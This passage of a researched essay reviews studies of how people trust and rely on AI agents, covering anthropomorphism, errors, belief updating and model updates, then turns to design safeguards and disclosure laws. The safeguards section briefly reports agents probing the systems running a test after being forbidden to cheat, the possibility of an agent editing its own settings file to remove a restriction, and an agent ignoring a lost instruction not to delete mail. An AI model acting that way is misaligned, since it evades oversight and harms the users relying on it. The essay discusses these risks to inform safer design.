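The students' trust varied with the task, even though the agent stayed the same. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10 out of 5, and this was also where they most wanted the agent to ask before acting, at 4.65. Checking the assignment had higher stakes but did not cause the same reaction, perhaps because the students could verify the result themselves. Some regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they thought it had done the job well. The researchers call this "delegation regret".

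A single rating of how human or intelligent OpenClaw seemed could not explain these differences, because the students were all judging the same agent. Researchers would need to measure reliance separately for each kind of action, especially actions that users cannot undo. The sample of twenty students is also small. The email could not be recalled and somebody else would see it, so it is unclear which of these worried the students more.

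Observing what users do would be better than asking them. The system in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) lets people either perform an operation themselves or hand it to an agent, so researchers can record when they delegate. An experiment on anthropomorphism could use such a system and randomly assign people to one of two versions of an agent that are equally capable but differ in manner. Researchers could then record which permissions people grant, whether they open a preview and how quickly they step in when something goes wrong.

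An experiment would also have to distinguish more reliance from worse reliance. Suppose an agent drafts 100 emails, 20 of which contain a serious mistake. Users of the plain version send 60 unread, including 12 faulty ones. Users of the friendly version send 80 unread, including only 8 faulty ones. The friendly group relies on the agent more, but its reliance is better calibrated because it checks fewer of the good drafts and more of the faulty ones. Counting only the emails sent unread would wrongly suggest that friendliness had done harm.

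Finally, before the agent acts, the researchers should ask participants to predict what it will do. If people skip the preview because the friendly version led them to expect a request for permission that never comes, anthropomorphism has changed their reliance by causing a wrong prediction. They might instead skip it because the email is unimportant, and a rating of the agent's mind taken afterwards would not distinguish the two cases.

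## How reliance changes after errors and with experience

Most experiments on reliance give people a few minutes with an unfamiliar system. People who work with an agent for months see it succeed and fail many times, and each result may change what they let it do next. How they interpret a result depends partly on how human they think the agent is. Someone who judges an agent by the ability model will take a mistake no sensible person would make as proof of general incompetence, and a clear, well-organised plan as proof that it understands the job. But an AI may fail absurdly at one task and do the next very well, or write a fluent plan for a job it then gets wrong. A few results could therefore lead people to rely on it too little or too much.

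### A question about car seats

Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, to test how people react to absurd mistakes. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a stock of prepared questions and shows the prewritten answer. When the match is poor, the parent gets sound advice on a question she didn't ask.

Suppose she asks which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might tell her whether to install the seat in the front or the back of the car, or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps her choose a seat, but a person could conceivably make the first mistake and would be very unlikely to make the second.

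Dreyfuss and Raux searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which users had asked the same question in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents then rated how useful each answer was and estimated the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one was much more reasonable.

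In the main experiment, 905 people who had or were expecting children each read five conversations. Everyone first saw the same three useful answers. Then 451 saw two answers that were useless but reasonable, and the other 454 saw two that were both useless and unreasonable. After each conversation, participants estimated how likely Dewey was to answer a random parenting question correctly.

These estimates fell in both groups after the useless answers, but they fell 80% more among parents who had seen the unreasonable ones. Those parents' trust also fell 75% more. At the end, participants chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 39% of the parents who had seen unreasonable answers and 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15 people)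 asked Dewey at least one question. This is the most realistic measure, since nobody had told the parents to use Dewey, but the numbers are small.

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and parents rated most of its answers as very useful, so an absurd mistake did not mean that Dewey was worse overall. Absurd mistakes are also arguably less dangerous. A parent who asks about seats and gets advice on baby food knows at once that the answer is wrong, but a wrong answer that fits her question could lead her to buy an unsuitable seat. Users who react most strongly to absurd errors may be giving too little weight to plausible errors that could hurt them.

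The experiment had no group that saw a human adviser make the same mistakes, so it is unclear whether parents judged Dewey as they would judge a person or simply disliked irrelevant answers. A modern language model is also much less likely to confuse car seats with baby food, though it may make other mistakes that users find just as strange.

### Trusting plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides evidence on fluent, plausible work. In the study, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

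Before the agent acted, participants said whether they trusted its plan to produce a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that experts had rated fully correct, or distrusted one with a lower rating. Depending on the group, trust was calibrated in 75% to 97% of cases for the three jobs with correct plans, but in only 3% to 27% for the three with flawed plans.

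A simple explanation is that participants trusted nearly every plan. The following figures, calculated from the published results, are for the 63 participants who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Job | Agent's plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Agent got the job right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
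| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied, although the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The measure of calibration also has a weakness. Someone who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated, even though the agent usually went on to pay the bill correctly.

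Giving people more control did not make their trust better calibrated. Participants who could edit the plans slightly improved the currency plan but made the correct plans a little worse on average. Checking each action raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%. People who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had done a job correctly (a correlation of −0.20).

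An orderly plan is good evidence that a person can do a job, because they have usually thought it through. A language model can produce an equally orderly plan with the details wrong. Participants may have missed this difference, but Gaole He and colleagues did not ask them how human the agent seemed. Some may just have been in a hurry, since a correct result earned them only five pence. Today's agents would probably do most of these jobs correctly, so trusting every plan would do less harm on average, though the remaining failures might be no easier to spot.

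### Forgiveness and punishment

Two well-known findings appear to disagree about whether people are more forgiving of mistakes when a system is human-like. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the paper calls trust resilience. Greater uncertainty strengthened this effect, but the differences between advisers largely disappeared when the advisers made human-like attempts to repair trust.

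In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) repeated the experiment with 60 people who had to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. Their advisers were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the accuracy of the advice fell in stages from 100% to zero. The decline in trust varied by adviser, but there was little evidence of resilience for any of them. Resilience would have been a doubtful benefit anyway, because all the advice was wrong by the last stage and any remaining trust was badly calibrated.

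Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) found in *Blame the Bot* that people can treat a chatbot more harshly when it is human-like. In one of their experiments, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Half read a version designed to make them angry, in which the camera also came late and customer service kept passing them between employees. All the participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and called itself "I". The chat ended without a clear solution.

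Angry participants gave Jamie an average of 2.09 stars out of five, compared with 2.58 for the automated centre. Calm participants rated Jamie slightly higher than the centre, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers used a sad story instead, participants clearly preferred Jamie, so the penalty came from anger, not bad moods in general. The anger came from a story participants were given before they met the chatbot, so these results do not show that a human-like system's errors cause more anger.

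A further experiment suggests that high expectations put Jamie at a disadvantage. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much they expected the chatbot to do for them and, afterwards, how much it had done.

| | Expected before the chat | Rated after the chat | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamie | 5.50 | 3.88 | 1.62 |
| Automated centre | 4.94 | 4.09 | 0.85 |

Jamie fell further short of expectations for both calm and angry participants, but only the angry ones became less willing to buy from the company. This effect disappeared when Jamie clearly solved the problem or warned people beforehand not to expect too much. Some of this evidence is statistically weak, including the test of whether expectations explain why angry and calm customers reacted differently.

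*Who Is to Blame?* offers a similar explanation for another result. After failing at a game with on-screen agents, participants trusted a dog-like agent most, perhaps because they had expected little of it. However, they had rated all the agents equally trustworthy before the game, which does not fit this explanation well.

The findings on forgiveness and punishment could both be right, because they come from different situations. When people are guessing and the advice slowly gets worse, they can't be sure that a particular answer is wrong, so they can give a human-like adviser the benefit of the doubt. An angry customer knows that nobody has fixed the camera problem. The advisers also started out reliable, whereas Jamie had no good record to offset its failure. The outcomes differed too: one was trust in advice and the other was satisfaction with a company. A user could forgive an agent's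 mistake and still be annoyed with the company that sells it.

The Dewey experiment suggests that the kind of error also matters. A mistake that a tired or distracted person might make is easier to excuse than one that nobody would make. A human-like appearance therefore probably protects a system most when it has done well before, the user is calm, and its mistakes look human or are hard to recognise. No single experiment has varied all these conditions. The protective effect is also the less certain of the two, given the result of the replication.

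### Regretting a job done well

People can also be unhappy with an agent that has made no error. Pochampally and colleagues found this among students using OpenClaw and call it delegation regret. A student may like the email an agent wrote to her professor and still be upset that the agent sent it before she saw it. The researchers compare this with studies of airline pilots, who were sometimes surprised when cockpit automation did something correct but unexpected.

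This kind of regret comes from wrongly predicting what the agent will do, which a success rate does not measure. A new human assistant would probably show you the first email before sending it, and the student may have expected the same of the agent. All 20 participants had used ChatGPT but none had used OpenClaw, so their regret might fade once they learn when it asks for permission. They might also become stricter about what they let it do. A single 45-minute session cannot show whether either would happen.

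Users may not act on such preferences. In *Delegating or Doing?*, 73 students managed a test website by completing 16 tasks, such as creating posts, looking up users and deleting accounts. One group had only ordinary menus, another could choose between menus and an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. Students were no less likely to delegate deletions than harmless look-ups. Using the assistant saved clicks but not time.

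How much students used the assistant varied far more from person to person than from task to task. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation:

variation between people / (variation between people + remaining variation)

The result was 0.50, on a scale where 0 means that people did not differ consistently and 1 means that all the variation came from differences between them. Some of the consistent difference may reflect the instructions, since half of the students who had the assistant were told to rely on it.

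In the OpenClaw study, by contrast, trust depended strongly on the task. The results may differ because those students rated their trust, while the website recorded what people did. Also, unlike emailing a professor, deleting a post from a test website has no social consequences, and the software showed the changed page right after each action.

### How slowly beliefs change

Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* revised their beliefs about a simulated AI only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. If users swung between too much and too little reliance, their beliefs should change sharply after each success or failure. Participants saw ten of the AI's answers in each of three tasks, and the order of the tasks varied. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the questions about images. Participants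 who started with the images carried some of their confidence in the AI into grammar, where it was usually wrong.

Participants' expectations therefore depended on their earlier experience. Their own impressions of the AI carried over from the earlier task, and its true accuracy in that task did not improve the prediction any further. Initial estimates also varied with general trust in automation, and were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

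After each answer within a task, a user who follows Bayes' rule should change her estimate by

(result − current estimate) / (*n* + *t*)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of earlier answers that her initial estimate is worth, and *t* is the number of answers she has now seen. Suppose she starts at 80% and treats this as worth nine answers. One wrong answer should lower her estimate by 0.8/10, or 8 points, to 72%. A typical participant would have lowered it by about 4 points, to 76%.

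The researchers estimated *n* by asking participants how far one right or wrong answer would change their minds. Participants changed their minds less than they had said they would. But if their predictions were imprecise, they would look slower to learn than they really were.

The parents who read Dewey's answers reacted strongly to the strangest ones, but this does not necessarily conflict with slow learning. Users may give little weight to most errors, such as an ordinary mistake about whether a sentence is grammatical, and still change their minds a lot after a bizarre one.

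None of these experiments has recorded the same person relying too much on a system and later too little. That longer swing is inferred from short reactions. The Dewey experiment compared two groups over about five minutes, and Crolic and colleagues' experiments measured reactions to one chat. Gaole He and colleagues recorded trust in six jobs during one session. The belief-updating experiment followed the same people from one decision to the next, but only for 30 decisions in a single session.

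Reliance on older voice assistants fell and stayed low. According to interviews cited in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), people expected more of Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa than the assistants could do. After repeatedly reaching these limits, they used the assistants only for menial tasks. This response is reasonable, but it can persist after an assistant improves, because a user who only sets timers gets no evidence of the improvement.

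### Finding reasons to carry on

People who work with language models every day often keep using them after failures. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, all but one of whom used language models. The paper describes a repeating cycle in which a failure draws attention to a risk, and the user does extra work to reduce it and then finds a reason to accept the risk that remains.

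For example, a student whose chatbot invents a reference might start checking every reference. She might then tell herself that the chatbot still saves time, or that she uses it only for unimportant tasks. The next failure starts the cycle again. Another common reason for continuing to use AI, mentioned in the study's title, is the fear of falling behind colleagues who use it. Students who were not native English speakers also argued that the models put them on a more equal footing with native speakers.

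Viana and colleagues cite research in which people forgave a system's errors more readily when they thought of it as a social actor that could make mistakes. They also found that users switch between treating a model as a tool and as something like a person, depending on which view helps them cope with a particular risk.

This kind of forgiveness can hide a pattern in the agent's errors. Suppose an agent always misreads dates in which the day comes before the month. A user who sees each wrong booking as a slip, like one a competent person might make on a bad day, may forgive it five times. A user who thinks of the agent as a program is perhaps more likely to look for a cause, and then to write out the name of the month.

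People's reliance on a chatbot can change even if they keep using it. A student who checks every reference relies on the chatbot less than one who copies them, even if both use it daily. The interviews cannot show how much each student's reliance changed, because participants described past experiences in a single conversation. They may also have remembered their decisions as more orderly than they were.

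Surveys have a similar weakness. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults and found that people who had already used AI for a task were more willing to let an agent automate it. Good experiences may have made them more willing, or they may have tried AI for the task because they were already willing.

Few studies cover long periods. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* includes five studies of human-likeness, only one of which looked at long-term use. In that study, people who saw their virtual assistant as more human-like also had more faith in its integrity. But the participants were existing users, so the study may have missed people who gave up the assistant after it disappointed them. Researchers can follow users for longer, as they did in the British experiment where people talked to a chatbot for four weeks.

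### When the provider replaces the model

What users learn about an agent is useful only while the agent keeps behaving the same way. Viana and colleagues point out that earlier household technologies such as televisions stayed much the same after people bought them, so habits could settle. They argue that language models keep changing, so users never finish adapting, but they did not compare the same users before and after an update.

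When a provider puts a new model behind the same name and voice, users may have no reason to think that anything has changed, whereas they would know that they had to get to know a new colleague. Thinking of the model as human-like could make this worse, since people don't normally acquire new abilities and weaknesses overnight. There is little direct evidence, but the research on beliefs suggests what might happen.

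Suppose an agent has succeeded at 45 of a user's last 50 tasks, so she puts its success rate at 90%. The provider then replaces the model with one that succeeds at 70% of the kind of tasks she gives it. If she follows Bayes' rule but doesn't know about the change, she will give each of the 50 old results as much weight as each new one.

| How the user learns | Further jobs before her estimate falls to 80% |
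|---|---|
| Knows about the change and counts her old experience as only 2 results | About 2 |
| Doesn't know about the change and follows Bayes' rule | About 50 |
| Doesn't know about the change and moves half as far after each result | About 150 |

This calculation assumes that the slow learning seen over ten answers continues over many more, which nobody has established. A user might also notice a run of failures and suspect a change, but chance makes this difficult. She would expect one failure in ten jobs with the old model and three with the new one, yet there is about a 15% probability that she would see no more than one in her first ten jobs with the new model.

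Her knowledge of the old model's weak spots may still be a fair guide to the new one's, because questions that are hard for one language model tend to be hard for others. She can rely less on what she knows about how the old model behaves, since even models from the same company can differ greatly in how generous they are or how often they cheat. If a user has stopped checking whether her agent takes shortcuts and learns that it has been updated, she would have good reason to start checking again.

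An improved model causes the opposite problem. Users may keep checking work that no longer needs checking, or never give the agent a task that its predecessor failed.

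## What designers, trainers and regulators have tried

Designers can try to prevent mistaken forecasts by changing how human a system seems, what users know about it, or what they can see and stop before it acts. Developers can change how the model behaves, and lawmakers have mostly required companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Much of this work aims to make systems seem less human. But a user could stop thinking of her agent as a person and still not foresee that it will delete her old email. Freire and colleagues sensibly want to judge remedies by the harms and misconceptions they reduce, rather than by how much less human a system seems. For an agent, the test is whether a remedy helps people forecast what it will do or rely on it to the right degree.

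### Names, sympathy and the word "I"

Researchers often recommend removing human-like cues, which is easy to do, but the cues interact. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, which Freire and colleagues review, sympathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it identified itself as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. A designer who replaces "Emma" with "Support Bot" but keeps "I'm so sorry to hear that" may therefore do little to make the chatbot seem less human. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, changing "I" to "the system" made no difference to how human a system seemed.

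Even when such changes work, they may not improve people's forecasts, because people project human choices even onto systems with few humanlike cues. Participants who forecast GPT-4o's choices did this, for example, although they had not chatted with it and it had no name or face. The best evidence that a plainer presentation helps is Dreyfuss and Raux's small comparison between "Morgan" and the "black box".

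Removing humanlike cues also takes away something many users want. After the four-minute chats in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants whether they would prefer a system more or less humanlike than the one they had just talked to, and 76.2% answered "more" or "much more". This preference was stronger in countries culturally more distant from the United States, so users elsewhere could lose more from a design rule based on American tastes.

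Some participants may have found this chatbot too restrained because it could not claim emotions. But they had paid most attention to how the conversation went, which a designer could probably improve without having the chatbot claim feelings. The question also followed a chat about everyday subjects such as food, and people might want something different from an agent that can use their bank account.

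Some researchers propose a compromise. Pavone and colleagues, cited by Freire and colleagues, recommend combining a friendly tone and a simple avatar with a clear statement that the system is AI. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests letting users adjust a chatbot's personality, as in a role-playing game, so that they notice its character is a setting. He also suggests having the chatbot occasionally break character to remind users what it is.

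Letting users adjust a model's personality may teach them that its warmth is easy to switch on. But someone who moves a slider to "cautious" might reasonably expect an agent to ask before it spends money, even though the slider changes only its tone.

### Explaining how a system works

Pilots and drivers tend to control a machine better when they understand it. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Rismani and her colleagues tested whether this kind of understanding also helps people catch a writing assistant's mistakes.

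The 48 participants knew little about such assistants. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use one, meant to give them a "functional" mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it works, meant to give them a "structural" mental model. This second group learned, for example, that a language model produces likely continuations of the text and that the program filters these before showing any.

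All participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed the tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had programmed it to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

A short test confirmed that the longer video had taught the structural group more about how the assistant worked. However, their letters contained more mistakes, as counted by Grammarly (*d* = 0.67), and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, clarity and tone. The structural group also tended to find the assistant easier to use, so the explanation may have made them too trusting. Or they may have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their spelling.

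This is fairly weak evidence that explanations do harm. The result was reversed in a pilot with eight people, where 22% of the suggestions the functional group accepted contained mistakes, compared with 11% for the structural group. In the main experiment, 67% of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group, which could easily affect spelling and grammar. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained which suggestions people accepted, but 48 participants are too few to rule it out.

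Understanding how the assistant worked was also unlikely to help much in this experiment. The program chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so participants couldn't predict the wrong ones from the assistant's design and had to read carefully. Understanding is more useful when it helps users anticipate where a model will fail. Someone who knows that a long task can push her instructions out of a model's input has a reason to be careful with a large inbox. She wouldn't learn this from a general lesson on how language models predict text.

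Technical teaching does not reliably make systems seem less human either. According to Freire and colleagues, students who attended week-long programming workshops with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa came to see it as more intelligent and felt closer to it, but did not see it as significantly less human-like. Ratings of human-likeness can be a poor measure of what people have learned, though. The machine video that Chen and colleagues tested left such ratings unchanged, but its viewers accepted fewer self-contradictory answers.

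### Plans, confirmations and permissions

Rismani and colleagues conclude that designers may help users more by improving a system's controls than by explaining how it works. They propose showing writers how good a suggestion is likely to be, or prompting them to reflect before accepting it. Their experiment did not test this, because both groups had the same controls. With agents, designers can also use software to stop an action the model has proposed before it takes effect.

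Designers can show users the agent's plan. Gaole He and colleagues found that people trusted nearly every plan, including flawed ones, so showing the plan is not enough. A plan is probably more useful if it describes consequences the user can judge. For example, "tidy the inbox" sounds harmless, but "permanently delete 4,000 messages, including 60 from your bank" would make most people pause.

Another option is a confirmation step, which holds an action until the user approves it. Users can then correctly expect an agent to ask before sending an email, as the students wanted OpenClaw to do, whatever the model would otherwise have done. But they still have to read the request. The writing assistant had a similar step, since suggestions entered the letter only when the participant chose them. Most participants noticed mistakes in the suggestions, but some apparently accepted faulty ones without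 correcting them.

If an agent asks permission for 200 harmless steps, its user will probably learn to click "approve" without reading, although people may look more carefully at a payment than at a spelling mistake. It makes more sense for the agent to ask only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

Designers can also enforce limits that do not depend on anyone's approval. To delete a message, the model writes a command, the agent program passes it to the mail service, and the mail service carries it out. If the agent's account has no permission to delete, the mail service rejects the command. Telling the agent in conversation not to delete anything works only if the model follows the instruction.

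| Safeguard | What prevents a wrong deletion | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to ask first | The instruction is still in the model's input, and the model follows it | Typing a sentence |
| A confirmation step in the software | The user reads the request and notices the mistake | Time spent on every deletion, including the correct ones |
| No permission to delete | The mail service refuses the command | Deleting all unwanted mail herself |

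The first two can look identical during a trial because the agent asks before deleting in both cases. The difference appears only when the model loses the instruction or doesn't follow it, as happened to Summer Yue with OpenClaw.

If an agent lacks permission to delete mail, the mail service will reject a delete command whether the user pictures the agent as a conscientious secretary or a text-predicting machine. It will also reject the command if the provider has just replaced the model with one that behaves differently. The user needs to know only this one setting to predict correctly that the agent won't delete her mail, so a complete beginner can predict it as well as an engineer can.

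Permissions give only coarse control, however. A mail service can stop an agent from sending any email, but it can't block only the rude ones. A spending limit of $200 caps the loss on a single purchase, but the agent can still buy the wrong ticket for $190. The user still has to predict what the agent will do within its limits, or check its work.

The limit also has to be kept where the agent cannot change it. When Kouremetis forbade models to cheat, some began probing the systems that ran the test. An agent that can edit its own settings file may be able to remove a restriction stored there.

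Sometimes designers can make a mistake reversible instead of preventing it. If the mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, the agent can clear the inbox and the user can still recover any message she wants back during that time. This is often better than forbidding deletion, provided the agent cannot also empty the trash.

### Making agents behave as people expect

Developers could also change the agent to behave more as its users expect. They would first need to know how it behaves, which they can't learn from its task completion rate alone. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by looking for shared values and the other by making threats. A test that records only the discount would rate them equally.

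The paper describes a similar problem in robotics. One simple controller ran its motors either at full power or not at all. It scored as well as ordinary controllers in standard simulations, but could damage a real machine. Cherep and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine the sequence of an agent's actions, and to change one feature of its surroundings at a time to see how its behaviour changes.

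For an email agent, this could mean giving it the same instructions with 50 messages and then with 50,000. Such a test before release might have revealed the failure that surprised Yue, but only if somebody had thought to vary the inbox size. Cherep and colleagues draw a related lesson from animal research, where failing to detect an ability does not prove that it is absent. Similarly, failing to detect unwanted behaviour in an agent does not prove that the agent will never show it.

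These tests show what an agent does but not what its users expect. To measure predictability, a developer would also have to ask users for forecasts, as He and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Users could predict whether an agent will ask, stop or carry on in a given situation, and the developer could run the agent many times in that situation and count how often the predictions were right. Where most users are wrong, the developer can change the agent or warn them about that behaviour.

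Training an agent to choose as the average person does would remove only part of the error. In He and colleagues' model, a person whose own choice is *a* would then expect the agent to choose ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)*m*, while it actually chooses the human average *m*. The remaining error is

ρ(*a* − *m*)

In the plain sharing game, the average gift was about 27 tokens and ρ was 0.35. Someone who would give 50 tokens would expect the agent to give about 35, which is 8 too many. Only people whose own choices are average would predict the agent's gift exactly.

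It might also be a worse agent. People in that experiment valued about 300 tokens in 60 days no more than 150 in 30 days. An agent that managed savings this impatiently would be easier to predict, but it would pass up very good returns. A better aim is to match expectations that nearly everybody shares and that can be met with little loss, such as stopping when told to and reporting failures honestly. Anthropic's mixed results leave it uncertain whether training can reliably produce such conduct.

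One objection to making agents behave more like people is that users may then expect human conduct in situations where the agents still differ. Suppose one agent departs from what a human assistant would do in 30 of 100 situations. It is so obviously strange that its user checks 80% of those 30 cases and misses only six departures. A more human-like agent is easier to predict on average, since it departs in only ten situations, but its user has stopped checking and misses all ten.

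These numbers are invented, but parents' reactions to the chatbot Dewey suggest that the concern is realistic. Absurd answers put parents off more than reasonable answers that were equally unhelpful. Removing only the absurd errors could therefore increase people's reliance on a system more than the improvement warrants.

The objection is weaker when an agent's remaining oddities are harmless or when software limits guard against them. It also holds only if users' checking falls faster than the number of departures, which will vary with the user and the task. If the user in the example had kept checking even half of the ten cases, the more human-like agent would have been safer. Developers would have to measure users' checking as well as the agent's behaviour to know which agent is safer.

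### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on making sure people know when they are dealing with AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed only the duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December 2026.

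The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines on Article 50 that the notice should help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Under the guidelines, an agent that makes a booking or negotiates a contract must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. According to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, merely calling a system an "assistant" does not count as disclosure. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

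The guidelines are not binding. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. By early November, the Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered them in most of the EU's official languages.

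California's *CA SB243*, a law passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and to have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Chatbots used only for customer service or business operations are exempt (Skadden, *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law*, 2025), so the law would not cover an agent that only handles a shop's refunds. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction with an AI companion, though no more than once a day, and another every three hours during continued use.

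China's rules on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies had published them in April, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The rules cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not work assistants or customer service without it. The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that providers must tell users they are interacting with AI, and remind them with a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds that providers must remind users after two hours of continuous use.

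The Chinese rules go beyond disclosure. Providers may not aim to replace users' social contact or make users dependent. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) also lists a ban on emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. This ban addresses reliance more directly than a disclosure notice does, but it applies only to the emotional services the rules cover.

A notice that a system is AI would not have corrected the forecasts in the main experiments, because the participants already knew. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told people they were talking to a chatbot, and He and colleagues told people that a chatbot had made the choices they were predicting. Yue had instructed her agent herself. These people lacked information about how the particular system would behave.

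Disclosure is more useful to people who come across somebody else's agent. A landlord who learns that an agent wrote the offer in his inbox can ask whether the tenant has approved it. A notice would help the agent's own user more if it described the agent's behaviour, for example by warning that it will buy non-refundable tickets without asking. A good time to show this would be when the agent requests authorisation, which is when the Commission already wants it to identify itself.
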